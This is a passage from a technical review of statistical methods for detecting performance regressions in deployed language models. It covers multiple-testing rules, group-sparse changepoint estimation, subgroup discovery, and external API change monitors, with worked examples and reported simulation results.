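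The e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule then ranks the K slices from largest to smallest detector value, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), and flags the first r slices. With 400 slices and α = 0.001, the threshold for the r-th value is 400,000/r. The detector values below are invented.

| Rank r | Detector value | Threshold | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310,000 | 400,000 | No |
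| 2 | 180,000 | 200,000 | No |
| 3 | 140,000 | 133,333 | Yes |
| 4 | 105,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 20,000 | 80,000 | No |

If no lower-ranked slice reaches its threshold either, the rule names the top four slices. The Bonferroni version, which requires 400,000 from every slice, would name none. A damaged slice in the running example takes about 15 days to reach 100,000 and 17 days to reach 400,000.

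The proof does not require independent slices, because expected values add up in the same way whether or not the slices are correlated. If the rule names r slices, each has a detector value of at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/K times that value. Each undamaged slice on the list adds 1/r to the false share of the list, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the undamaged slices' detector values. There are at most K undamaged slices, and each one's detector has an expected value of at most the expected time, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected time.

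A provider that wants an ordinary false discovery rate, with no allowance for time, can replace e-detectors with e-processes, whose expected value stays at or below 1 however long monitoring lasts, but late changes then take longer to detect. With one choice of weights that Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest, a change on day 365 could take about 15 days longer to detect in the running example.

### Each detector has to allow for all the data

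The slices don't have to be independent, but each slice's detector has to remain valid when the provider can see the data from every slice, because the decision to stop may depend on all of them. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an example in which the second stream always shows the first stream's next value. A provider watching both can look ahead in the first stream before deciding when to stop, which invalidates a detector that is valid for the first stream alone.

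A monitor could create this problem by accident if it sends a set of questions in Danish on Monday and a Norwegian translation on Tuesday, because Monday's scores then help to predict Tuesday's. Noise that slices share only within a day does not cause this problem. For normally distributed scores, the provider needs to know each slice's usual level and variance given the past, but not the correlations between slices.

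If the grader's strictness drifts, the condition fails because yesterday's scores across all slices help predict today's. If those scores predict a shortfall of 0.1 standard deviations today, L_t averages about 1.13 instead of 1, and the excess compounds daily. A provider can avoid this by predicting each day's score from past scores and using only the prediction error. Dandapanthula and Ramdas do this in a simulation where each count depends on the previous one, but the simulation assumes that the provider knows the exact form of that dependence.

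They also describe a detector for noise with an unknown distribution. It multiplies its evidence for a change by 1.5 when the score moves in the suspected direction and by 0.5 when it moves the other way, so the noise only has to be symmetric around the usual level, given the past observations. They tested it on 100 heavy-tailed streams in which every pair had a correlation of 0.5. After 200 observations without a change, the rule was flagging a stream in only one of 1,500 runs.

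### How much longer it takes to name the slices

Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran their main simulations on 100 independent streams, with a shift of half a standard deviation and a 5% error budget over 400 observations. The table shows how long each procedure took to identify 80% of the changed streams. SHEREF, by Lee and colleagues, divides each detector's value by the elapsed time and controls the false discovery rate only at fixed times.

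| Procedure | Runs with a false report when nothing changed | Observations needed, 10 streams changed | Observations needed, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Benjamini–Hochberg | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni version | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| Separate charts, no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |

The first report usually lists far fewer streams than have changed. When 50 streams changed, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule produced its first report after about 29 observations, and that report listed two of the 50 on average.

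Raising an alarm without naming any stream is faster than naming one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the two tasks on 50 independent streams, with thresholds set for an average run length of 1,000. The table gives the average delay until the first alarm or report.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Streams changed | e-Benjamini–Hochberg | Mei's total | Xie and Siegmund | Mei's total with Chan's transformation |
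|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 43.6 | 37.2 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 26.8 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

When five streams changed, identifying one of them took up to about 40% longer than the fastest global alarm. When 25 changed, it took about three times as long. A global alarm can add up weak evidence from all 25 streams, but evidence that 24 streams have changed doesn't prove that the 25th has. The comparison slightly favors two of the global procedures, Xie and Siegmund's and the transformed total. For the smaller shift in 25 streams, each had raised a false alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with 2.6% for the e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule, despite similar average run lengths.

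A provider can wait for a fast global alarm and then read the list from the e-detectors, either at once or a few days later. The bound on false discoveries still holds, because it covers every stopping rule based on the monitored data. If user complaints prompt the provider to look at the list, the detectors also have to remain valid given the complaints. They might not if, for example, people complain about a server problem before it affects the probe scores.

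## What is gained by knowing which slices belong together?

In the earlier calculation, a provider that knew which four slices an update had damaged needed 1.2 days of data to detect the loss, while one that tested all 400 slices separately waited about eight days for its first correct alarm. A provider rarely knows which slices an update will damage, but it may know which ones are likely to be damaged together. Statisticians call a change group-sparse if it affects few groups of streams but many of the streams in each affected group. The losses after multilingual training roughly had this form, since they fell on a few kinds of task in Indian languages.

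### Testing group averages

Suppose the 20 languages fall into five families of four. The provider can then form 100 groups, each covering one family on one task, and one of them contains exactly the four damaged slices. The other settings stay as before: a known update date, 50 fresh prompts per slice a day, a 10% flip rate, independent noise, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

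With 100 tests instead of 400, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 3.66 to 3.29 standard errors. The true loss then has to be 4.13 standard errors, which takes 683 prompts. The group collects 200 a day, so the provider waits about 3.4 days.

Other groupings do worse. If the provider groups slices by task, the medical group contains 16 undamaged slices, so its average falls by only 1 point. If the provider groups them by language, each damaged language has lost 5 points on one of 20 tasks, so its average falls by a quarter of a point.

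| Grouping | Fall in a damaged group's average | Days to flag a given damaged group | Days to flag at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups, one family on one task | 5 points | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| None (400 separate slices) | 5 points | 16 | 8 |
| 20 groups, one per task | 1 point | 13 | 13 |
| 20 groups, one per language | 0.25 points | 213 | 90 |

Flagging a given language takes even longer than detecting the fall in the overall average, which takes 124 days.

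Apart from the effect of the threshold, a group of m slices with j damaged ones takes m/j² times as long to flag as a single damaged slice, which explains these figures. Grouping therefore helps when j is larger than √m, the same condition under which the overall average beats a single slice. The medical group has 4 damaged slices out of 20, slightly fewer than √20, which is about 4.5. It still flags the damage slightly sooner than a test of one given slice, but only because 20 tests need a less strict threshold than 400.

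### Finding the direction of a change

An average gives every slice in a group the same weight. With independent noise, the best weights are proportional to the shifts themselves, which the provider doesn't know. Wang and Samworth (2017), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, estimate them from the data. Their method, called inspect, works on a complete record:

1. For each slice and each candidate date, it subtracts the average score before the date from the average after it, and divides the difference by its standard error. This gives a table with one row per slice and one column per date.
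2. It moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount λ, and sets entries smaller than λ to zero.
3. It finds the weights, one per slice, that make the weighted sum of the rows as large as possible. The squared weights have to add up to 1.
4. It applies these weights to the original table, which leaves a single row. The largest entry, ignoring its sign, gives the estimated change-point, and inspect reports a change if that entry exceeds a threshold.

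The third step works because a change leaves the same pattern in every damaged row. Without noise, each of these rows would peak at the true date and fall away on both sides, with a height proportional to that slice's shift. Noise in the undamaged rows has no such common pattern, but there are hundreds of these rows, so inspect removes most of their noise in the second step. In one simulation by Wang and Samworth, where 30 of 1,000 streams changed, the second step reduced the average angle between the estimated and ideal weights from 57 degrees (90 would be useless) to 34.

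*Estimation of high-dimensional change-points under a group sparsity structure* (Cai and Wang, 2021) adapts the method to groups that the user defines in advance. The adapted method, groupInspect, changes only the second step. For each group and date, it squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result is below λ√m, where m is the number of slices in the group, it sets the whole group to zero on that date. Otherwise, it shrinks all the group's entries by the same proportion.

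The benefit is visible in the earlier 60-day record, where a fault began after day 30 and shifted four slices by 1.12 standard deviations each. At the true date, each damaged slice has an entry of about 4.3, which both methods reduce to about 2.4 with the settings that the two papers recommend. But inspect leaves noise in about 22 of the 396 undamaged slices on any one date, while groupInspect leaves it in only one or two on average. groupInspect leaves less because four noisy entries in the same group are rarely large together, whereas a single one often exceeds the cut-off by chance.

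### How much the groups save

Both papers bound the error in the estimated weights. Let p be the number of slices, k the number of damaged ones, G the number of groups and s the number of damaged groups. Leaving out constants and the terms for the length of the record, the squared error is proportional to

- k log p for inspect;
- k + s log G for groupInspect.

The log p comes from having to find each damaged slice among all the others. Grouping replaces it with a similar quantity, log G, that counts only once per damaged group. Grouping doesn't remove the remaining k, which comes from estimating how far each damaged slice has shifted.

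In the running example, k log p is 4 × log 400, or about 24. With the 100 matching groups, k + s log G is 4 + log 100, or about 8.6. If an update damaged hard mathematics in all 20 languages and the provider had grouped slices by task, the figures would be 120 and 23. Grouping doesn't remove the k term, so with 400 slices the saving is at most about sixfold.

Cai and Wang proved a nearly matching lower bound for groups that don't overlap, so under some further conditions no other method could do much better. In their simulations, they kept the number of changed streams at 60 and packed them into larger and larger groups. The error fell at first and then levelled off, as the formula predicts.

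They also measured how accurately several methods located a single change in records of 1,000 observations, with the streams divided into ten equal groups. The table gives the average error, in observations, for a change of total size 1.

| Streams | groupInspect | inspect | Sum of squares | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 34.6 | 22.1 | 204 |
| 2,000 | 36.3 | 58.1 | 71.6 | 305 |

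Knowing the groups helped most for changes of moderate size. When changes were a quarter of that size, every method missed the date by more than 100 observations on average. Both inspect and groupInspect nearly always found the exact date when changes were four times the moderate size.

Cai and Wang then applied groupInspect to the daily share returns of 256 S&P 500 companies from 2007 to 2011, grouped into 11 industry sectors. The method reported 15 change-points, many of them in September and October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. No list of true change-points exists to check them against. The method assumes independent noise of constant size, but share prices across the market tend to move together, and returns become much more variable in a crisis. Two of the change-points fall on consecutive trading days, which looks more like a burst of volatility than two lasting shifts.

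Once a faster procedure has raised an alarm, a provider could use groupInspect to estimate when the change began, and use the weights to decide which groups to examine first. The method needs the complete record, including enough data from after the change, and Wang and Samworth explicitly leave aside the problem of detecting changes online.

The provider would have to deal with dependence over time beforehand. In Wang and Samworth's tests with 1,000 streams, inspect dated a change to within about 3 observations when the noise was independent, but the typical error was 30 observations when successive observations had a correlation of about 0.55. For noise shared across streams, Wang and Samworth adjust the weights using an estimate of the inverse covariance matrix.

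### When a wrong grouping is worse than none

The formula k + s log G favours groups because it suits cases where every slice in a damaged group has changed. *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (Huang and Zhang, 2009) analyses groups that are only partly affected. It studies regression, where the task is to estimate the effects of many variables when most effects are zero. Its error term has the same form, but k counts every member of an affected group, including those with no effect.

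In the running example, this gives the same ranking as the waiting times. Grouping by task gives 20 + log 20, or about 23, which is hardly better than the 24 without groups. Grouping by language gives 80 + 4 log 20, or about 92, because there are four damaged groups with 80 slices in total.

Huang and Zhang simulated 512 variables, 64 of which had an effect. In one run, those 64 filled 16 groups of four, and using the groups cut the estimation error from 34% to 4% of the size of the true effects. In another, the 64 were scattered over groups of 16, so only a quarter of each affected group had an effect, and using the groups raised the error from 36% to 67%.

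Small groups can also delay detection if they separate the damaged slices. Suppose the provider assigns each of the four Nordic languages to a different family of four, perhaps by sorting languages alphabetically. Each of those families then contains one damaged slice and three undamaged ones, and the first correct alarm takes about 26 days, compared with eight days without groups. If Danish and Norwegian share one group while Swedish and Icelandic share another, it takes about nine days, only slightly longer than without groups.

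Uneven group sizes cause a further problem. In Huang and Zhang's simulations, the grouped method favoured large groups and did worse than the ungrouped one when all the effects were in single-member groups. A provider that groups languages by family would have some single-member groups, because languages such as Basque have no close relatives.

### Testing at several levels

A provider that doesn't trust any one grouping can test several at once. Testing the 400 slices, the 100 family-and-task groups, the 20 tasks, the 20 languages and the overall average takes 541 tests. The Bonferroni correction remains valid even though many of the tests share prompts, and the threshold rises only to 3.74 standard errors. Flagging the Nordic medical group then takes 4.2 days instead of 3.4, and flagging a single damaged slice takes 16.8 days instead of 16.2.

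Overlapping groups offer a similar hedge within groupInspect. For example, Danish medical questions can belong to both a Nordic group and a medical group. The second step then has no simple formula, so Cai and Wang compute its result by repeated small adjustments. In their simulation with 19 groups, each sharing half its members with the next, groupInspect still estimated the weights more accurately than inspect did. Their guarantee weakens as each slice joins more groups. Huang and Zhang remark that the grouped regression method performs poorly when groups overlap, but they did not analyse that case.

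Moore, Chu and Zhu (2025), in *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data*, need no groups in advance, only an arrangement in which related streams are neighbours. They developed their method, ABCD, for satellite images, where a new building changes a cluster of adjacent pixels. It works as follows:

1. It divides the streams into blocks of neighbours, and repeats this for several block sizes, from one block containing everything down to small ones.
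2. Within each block, it links observations that resemble each other. For each candidate date, it counts the links that join two observations on the same side of the date. After a real change, there are more of these than chance would produce.
3. For each block size and date, it keeps the highest score of any block.
4. It averages these highest scores over the block sizes. The date with the largest average is the estimated change-point.

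Like Zhao and Feng, Moore and colleagues obtain a p-value by shuffling the observations. Their first simulation compared ABCD with the same kind of test without blocks. It used 1,000 streams and 500 observations. The averages of neighbouring streams shifted, and the variance rose slightly. The total size of the shift in averages was always 1. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test detected the change.

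| Streams whose average changed | Without blocks | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 91% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 100% |
| 50 | 27% | 99% |
| 10 | 21% | 100% |

ABCD is less reliable when neighbouring pixels share noise. In simulated images of 100 pixels, nine of which changed, it detected the change and dated it to within ten observations in 95% to 98% of runs when the noise was independent and normal, but in only 53% to 65% when nearby pixels had correlated noise. The same difficulty arises when damaged slices share noise mainly with one another.

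Moore and colleagues also analysed 335 satellite images of the Natanz nuclear site in Iran. High-resolution photographs supported seven of the eight most significant changes that ABCD reported, and the evidence for the eighth was inconclusive. This wasn't an independent check, because the researchers had used photographs of the same site to prepare the data. The ordinary inspect method found the same seven changes, but ABCD also showed which part of the image had changed.

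A provider could treat its 400 slices as an image of 20 by 20 pixels, with related languages in adjacent rows and related tasks in adjacent columns. The result would depend on how the rows and columns are ordered, since each language can be next to at most two others. Like groupInspect, ABCD analyses complete records, and Moore and colleagues leave an online version to future work.

### Where groups come from

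Language families and task types are the obvious groups to start with because a provider can define them before it has any scores, but the damage may not follow them. In the model that Raj and colleagues trained, much of the loss came with a switch to answering in English, so grouping languages with non-Latin scripts might describe that failure better than any language family. For faults in the serving systems, it is more useful to group by server type, platform and session length, which cut across languages and tasks.

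Past updates provide more direct evidence. The provider can record how much each slice's score changed with every update and group slices that tended to rise and fall together. But few providers have enough updates for this. After ten updates, about one in 370 pairs of unrelated slices will have a correlation above 0.8 by chance. The 400 slices form 79,800 pairs, so about 200 unrelated pairs would look closely related. Patterns of damage also differ between models, so old updates may be a poor guide to a new model.

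Daily scores are much more plentiful, but grouping slices whose scores move together from day to day can give the wrong groups. These correlations come from how the provider measures the model, while the damage from an update depends on what retraining changed. If the provider translates the same questions into every language, scores for the same task will tend to move together across languages. If it uses a separate grader for each language, scores in the same language will tend to move together across tasks. In the running example, grouping by task takes 13 days to flag the damage, and grouping by language takes 213.

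Averaging also removes less noise when groups are learned from noise, because the slices in them share it. If the noise in the four Nordic medical slices had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their group test would take about 8.5 days instead of 3.4. Noise correlations help remove shared noise, but they are weak evidence about which slices an update will damage together.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

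A provider can search its prompts for groups instead of defining them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each prompt tests. It then clusters similar descriptions and keeps splitting the clusters until every branch ends in a single prompt, which produces a tree of nested groups, from broad skills to narrow ones. On a mathematics benchmark, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships in trigonometry.

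EvalTree reports a group as weak if its accuracy is significantly below a chosen level and the same is true of each sufficiently large subgroup. This finds weaknesses in one version of a model. To find regressions, a provider could keep the tree and test whether more answers in each group changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The provider would also need a stricter significance threshold, because EvalTree doesn't correct its tests for the number of groups.

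Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for deterioration directly. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has deteriorated by more than a set tolerance. It uses half the data to learn to predict which cases have got worse, and those cases form a candidate subgroup. It then uses the other half to test whether that subgroup has got worse. However many candidates it finds with the first half, it tests only one or a few on the second, so the search doesn't inflate the false alarm rate.

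Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT for a fixed model that is applied to new data. When a model that predicts hospital readmissions moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in one subgroup. The main cause was that the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently. In simulations with 8,000 cases from before the change and 8,000 from after it, SHIFT detected a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes in a small subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests.

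The subgroup at the hospital contained 42% of the patients, and the minimum subgroup size in the simulations was 5%. The four damaged slices in the running example contain 1% of the prompts. A provider could lower the minimum, but such a small subgroup is harder to learn from half the data. Most of the experiments used tables of patient or census data, although Singh and colleagues also detected falls in accuracy on online comments that they had converted to lists of numbers.

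An older experiment shows why testing on separate data matters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, gave 15 computer science students sets of photographs and asked them to describe where an image-recognition model was weak. Two algorithms had selected some of the sets as likely weak spots, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. They then checked each description on other photographs that matched it. Of the descriptions based on the two algorithms' sets, 73% and 49% identified a real weakness, compared with 35% of those based on random errors.

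A description that fitted most of the photographs in a set was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a category, even when the model handles the category well overall. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatic discovery as a source of hypotheses, each to be checked on all the examples that fit its description.

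A provider needs far fewer prompts to check a hypothesis than to search for one. If an algorithm flags a possible decline in medical answers in Nordic languages, the provider can write new prompts for that group and run a single test at the 5% level. This test needs only 247 prompts, the number calculated earlier for a slice picked in advance.

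## What have monitors of deployed models caught so far?

Researchers outside the AI companies have detected dozens of probable changes in commercial models, some with a one-letter prompt that costs cents a year to run. These tests detect changes whether or not they make the model worse for anyone. There is much less evidence on detecting a drop in performance that affects only a few slices, and it comes mainly from medical prediction models.

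### One letter an hour

The monitor in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a model the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the log probabilities the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. This works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23% of reachable endpoints (each being one model served by one provider) returned them.

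Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the monitor compares averages. It calculates each token's average log probability in two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, then averages the absolute differences between the windows over all tokens. It reports a change if the result is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

The researchers ran the monitor on 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the average rate they would have had about six, so this is unlikely to be luck.

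Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, the researchers chose a very strict alarm rule to avoid false positives, and its average run length and detection power in the field are unknown. The rule could also miss a gradual rollout. If a provider phases in a new version over a week, two adjacent daily windows differ by only about a seventh of the full change. The researchers suggest trying a CUSUM, which could add up these small steps.

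To measure power on known changes, they made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some on up to 512 more conversations, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table compares three ways of telling these versions from the originals. Discrimination is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

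| Method | Discrimination | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is that they cost less. The monitoring project DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped it after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

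### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the answer. At temperature 0, a model answers most prompts with the same first token every time, and a small change to the model rarely alters that token. When two tokens are tied, rounding determines which one the model returns, so both appear in repeated answers. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears.

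The monitor finds such prompts by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one at 78% of the 131 endpoints searched. The monitor then records 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts and collects three new answers to each at every check.

A single check is weak evidence that a model has changed. If an unchanged model picks each of two tied tokens half the time, its three answers to a prompt all agree a quarter of the time, which makes that prompt look changed. With five prompts, at least one looks changed in about 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the differences over the prompts and count a change only if the average stays low for at least four days and then high for at least four.

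Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Another entry, about a DeepSeek model, may explain two more changes at other providers that served the same model. The only confirmed detection was of a complete model replacement, which is much easier to detect than a small update.

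### Counting words

Enough ordinary text also reveals a new model. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured simple features of each text, such as its length and how positive it sounded, and compared the distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions, for example in the share of texts shorter than 150 words.

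One experiment measured the smallest detectable change by mixing texts from an older model and its successor in different proportions. With 22,000 texts per sample, a test on word counts always detected a 3-point difference in the successor's share, detected a 2-point difference in 84% of comparisons, and never detected a 1-point difference. The four damaged slices in the running example also make up 1% of the prompts, and the test missed a change of that size even when a different model wrote the affected texts.

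Dima and colleagues also instructed a Llama model that was writing book reviews to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The individual reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment across 3,000 of them fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. A version with "brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.48. The test easily detected both changes, but a provider could not have predicted from the added instruction which way the tone would move.

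### Different is not the same as worse

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than detecting that it has become worse, because most updates affect outputs on all kinds of prompts, even when the harm is sparse. Further training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so an update that harms medical answers in four languages can also shift the next-token probabilities after the letter "x". A monitor can therefore detect the change with a prompt unrelated to the harm.

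The same property makes the alarm hard to interpret. In one of the 37 suspected changes, an endpoint returned tokens with different names but the same probabilities. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The change probably made no difference to users.

Faults that affect few requests are harder to detect by sampling. When the Claude routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor taking 24 samples would have had an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request. One such sample changes a 24-sample average by only 1/24 of its own deviation, so the misrouted request's log probabilities would have had to differ by 24 on average to raise the statistic above 1.0. That is a factor of about 26 billion in the probabilities.

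| Test | Regression it could miss | Harmless change that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | A fault in 1% of requests, or a bug that appears only late in a session | New names for the same tokens |
| Prompts with tied answers | A faulty instruction that the provider adds only to medical questions | New hardware that rounds differently |
| Word counts | Wrong answers of the usual length in a few slices | Shorter answers that are just as good |

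In an earlier study from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart and found that performance had improved on some tasks and declined on others. But OpenAI had openly labelled these releases as different versions, and comparing them took thousands of queries.

A cheap difference test could trigger an expensive regression test. An outside user who doesn't know when a model changes could send "x" every hour and score all 400 slices only after an alarm, much as a provider would after a known update. The user would still need baseline scores from before the change, and would miss any regression that the first test didn't detect.

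### Quality scores that stay high as accuracy falls

Live traffic rarely comes with correct answers, so a provider might watch signs of quality that can be measured without them, such as whether repeated answers agree. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested such signs on models that decline during a long conversation. That decline is a different problem from a bad update, but every question in the test had a known answer, so the signs could be checked against them.

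GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns. At every turn the user reported new events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions did not get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole transcript, accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71%.

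The quality scores hardly reflected the collapse. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini at the start and near the end of the conversations.

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of the reasoning in repeated answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between repeated final answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

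A model that starts using a wrong stock figure can reason from it the same way every time. Its answers then become more alike as they become less accurate, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when similarity falls will miss the error.

Şenol then applied a CUSUM and four other detectors to these scores and to accuracy itself, testing whether they could detect the initial collapse, detect planned increases in difficulty, and warn before accuracy alone would have triggered an alarm. No detector passed any of the three tests. The collapse began at the first turn, which left no period of normal performance to use as a baseline.

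The planned increases were a fairer test, because Şenol used the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy was otherwise stable. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected the change within 33 turns in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. This was partly due to a design flaw, since the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without that restriction detected 14 of the 18 changes in Llama's conversations, but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change.

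The larger problem is the amount of data. With m conversations and a window of W turns, the smallest fall in accuracy that one test can detect 80% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate, is

(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √(mW),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall. If accuracy starts at 80% and the window is 20 turns, one conversation can reveal a fall of 24 points. Six conversations together can reveal 10 points, and 18 can reveal 5. Testing at every turn from 34 to 100 requires a stricter threshold, which raises the figures to 38, 15 and 9 points.

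When Şenol pooled conversations in groups of six, a CUSUM caught all the planned changes in both models and raised a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams that had no change. Four streams are far too few to confirm a 5% false-alarm rate. Pooling worked because every conversation in a group became harder at the same turn, as would happen if an update damaged every slice in a group.

The models are well behind today's best. Şenol found that a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well for the experiment to work, even on the hardest questions. Current models may not collapse as quickly, but the calculation of how much data a monitor needs applies to any model.

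### What companies monitor in practice

Few companies have published tests of their monitors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers, preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

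Most monitors compare a score with a fixed threshold, measure how far a distribution has moved, check outputs against rules, or have a language model grade them. Detecting changes within subgroups or slices gets less attention, as does investigating particular slices after an alarm. Those investigations are mostly done for older kinds of prediction model. For generative AI, engineers more often read logs and records of what the model did.

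The review covers only methods that practitioners developed or used, not the statistical literature. It could also have missed slice-level monitoring that companies keep private. Still, a sparse detector should help with the problems it reports. Practitioners complain of false and badly prioritised alerts, and the most common difficulty, mentioned in 31 of the 94 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a problem.

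### Subgroups in medical models

Hospitals have a similar problem when a prediction model gets worse for only some patients. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) applies a CUSUM to a clinical model's predictive values (the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct) in each of several patient subgroups. It weights each subgroup by the inverse of its standard deviation so that a noisy subgroup doesn't dominate. This can detect a decline in one of the chosen subgroups more easily than a test on all patients. But its power depends on how well those subgroups match the affected patients, each subgroup needs its own baseline data, and testing several subgroups requires a correction for multiple tests. A provider that monitors a language model by slice faces the same three difficulties.

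*KAISEN* (2026) also runs a CUSUM on subgroup streams, to monitor the fairness of clinical risk models, and reports average run length and detection delay. It calls this an initial probe, far from a validated clinical tool. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) finds its subgroups automatically by searching the training data for common combinations of attributes, then compares each subgroup's performance in a current window with that in a reference window.

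*Bayes Watch* (2023) analysed data fed to a palliative-care model in use at the Mayo Clinic and found a major change in a few of the many streams, which were input variables rather than patient groups. The clinic's researchers had already found this change, which occurred in early June 2020, and the analysis identified the variables that had suddenly gone flat. It also found a subtler change in late February that would have justified an investigation at the time. Because the analysis used old records, it doesn't show how quickly a live monitor would have detected either change. It also doesn't show that the model's predictions became worse, since it only found changes in the inputs.

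These studies don't resolve the hardest case, which is gradual decline within specific patient subgroups when data are limited. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists this as an open challenge, although it describes how a test on both a patient's characteristics and the correctness of the prediction can reveal a local decline while overall performance stays level.

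### The closest work on language models

There is no known trial of a sparse multi-stream detector on slices of a language model, though a company may well have run one without publishing it. Xie's proposal to monitor deployed models with change-point alarms includes no experiment.

The nearest published work follows a single stream. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a monitor for the text and images that generative AI systems receive and produce. It resembles the e-detectors described earlier, with the update

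M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λ_t × r_t).

Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses past data to choose a scoring function that should give higher values after a change. The return r_t is the new text's score minus the average score of stored texts from before the change. The factor λ_t is small enough to keep M_t from becoming negative. If nothing has changed, r_t should average about zero, whichever function the monitor chose.

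This lets the monitor learn what kind of change to look for as it runs, without the usual increase in false alarms. The guarantee on average run length holds only as the stored set grows, though 30 stored texts were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe used in clinics, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. When only a few recognisable features of the data had changed, the fastest version used a language model to propose which features to watch. A provider could use the same idea to discover slices, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it on hundreds of slices at once.

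### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would be to plant regressions in known slices of a model and replay the resulting scores to several detectors. Naveed and colleagues call for such fault injection in monitoring research generally. Researchers would then know when the change occurred and which slices it damaged, information the commercial API studies lacked.

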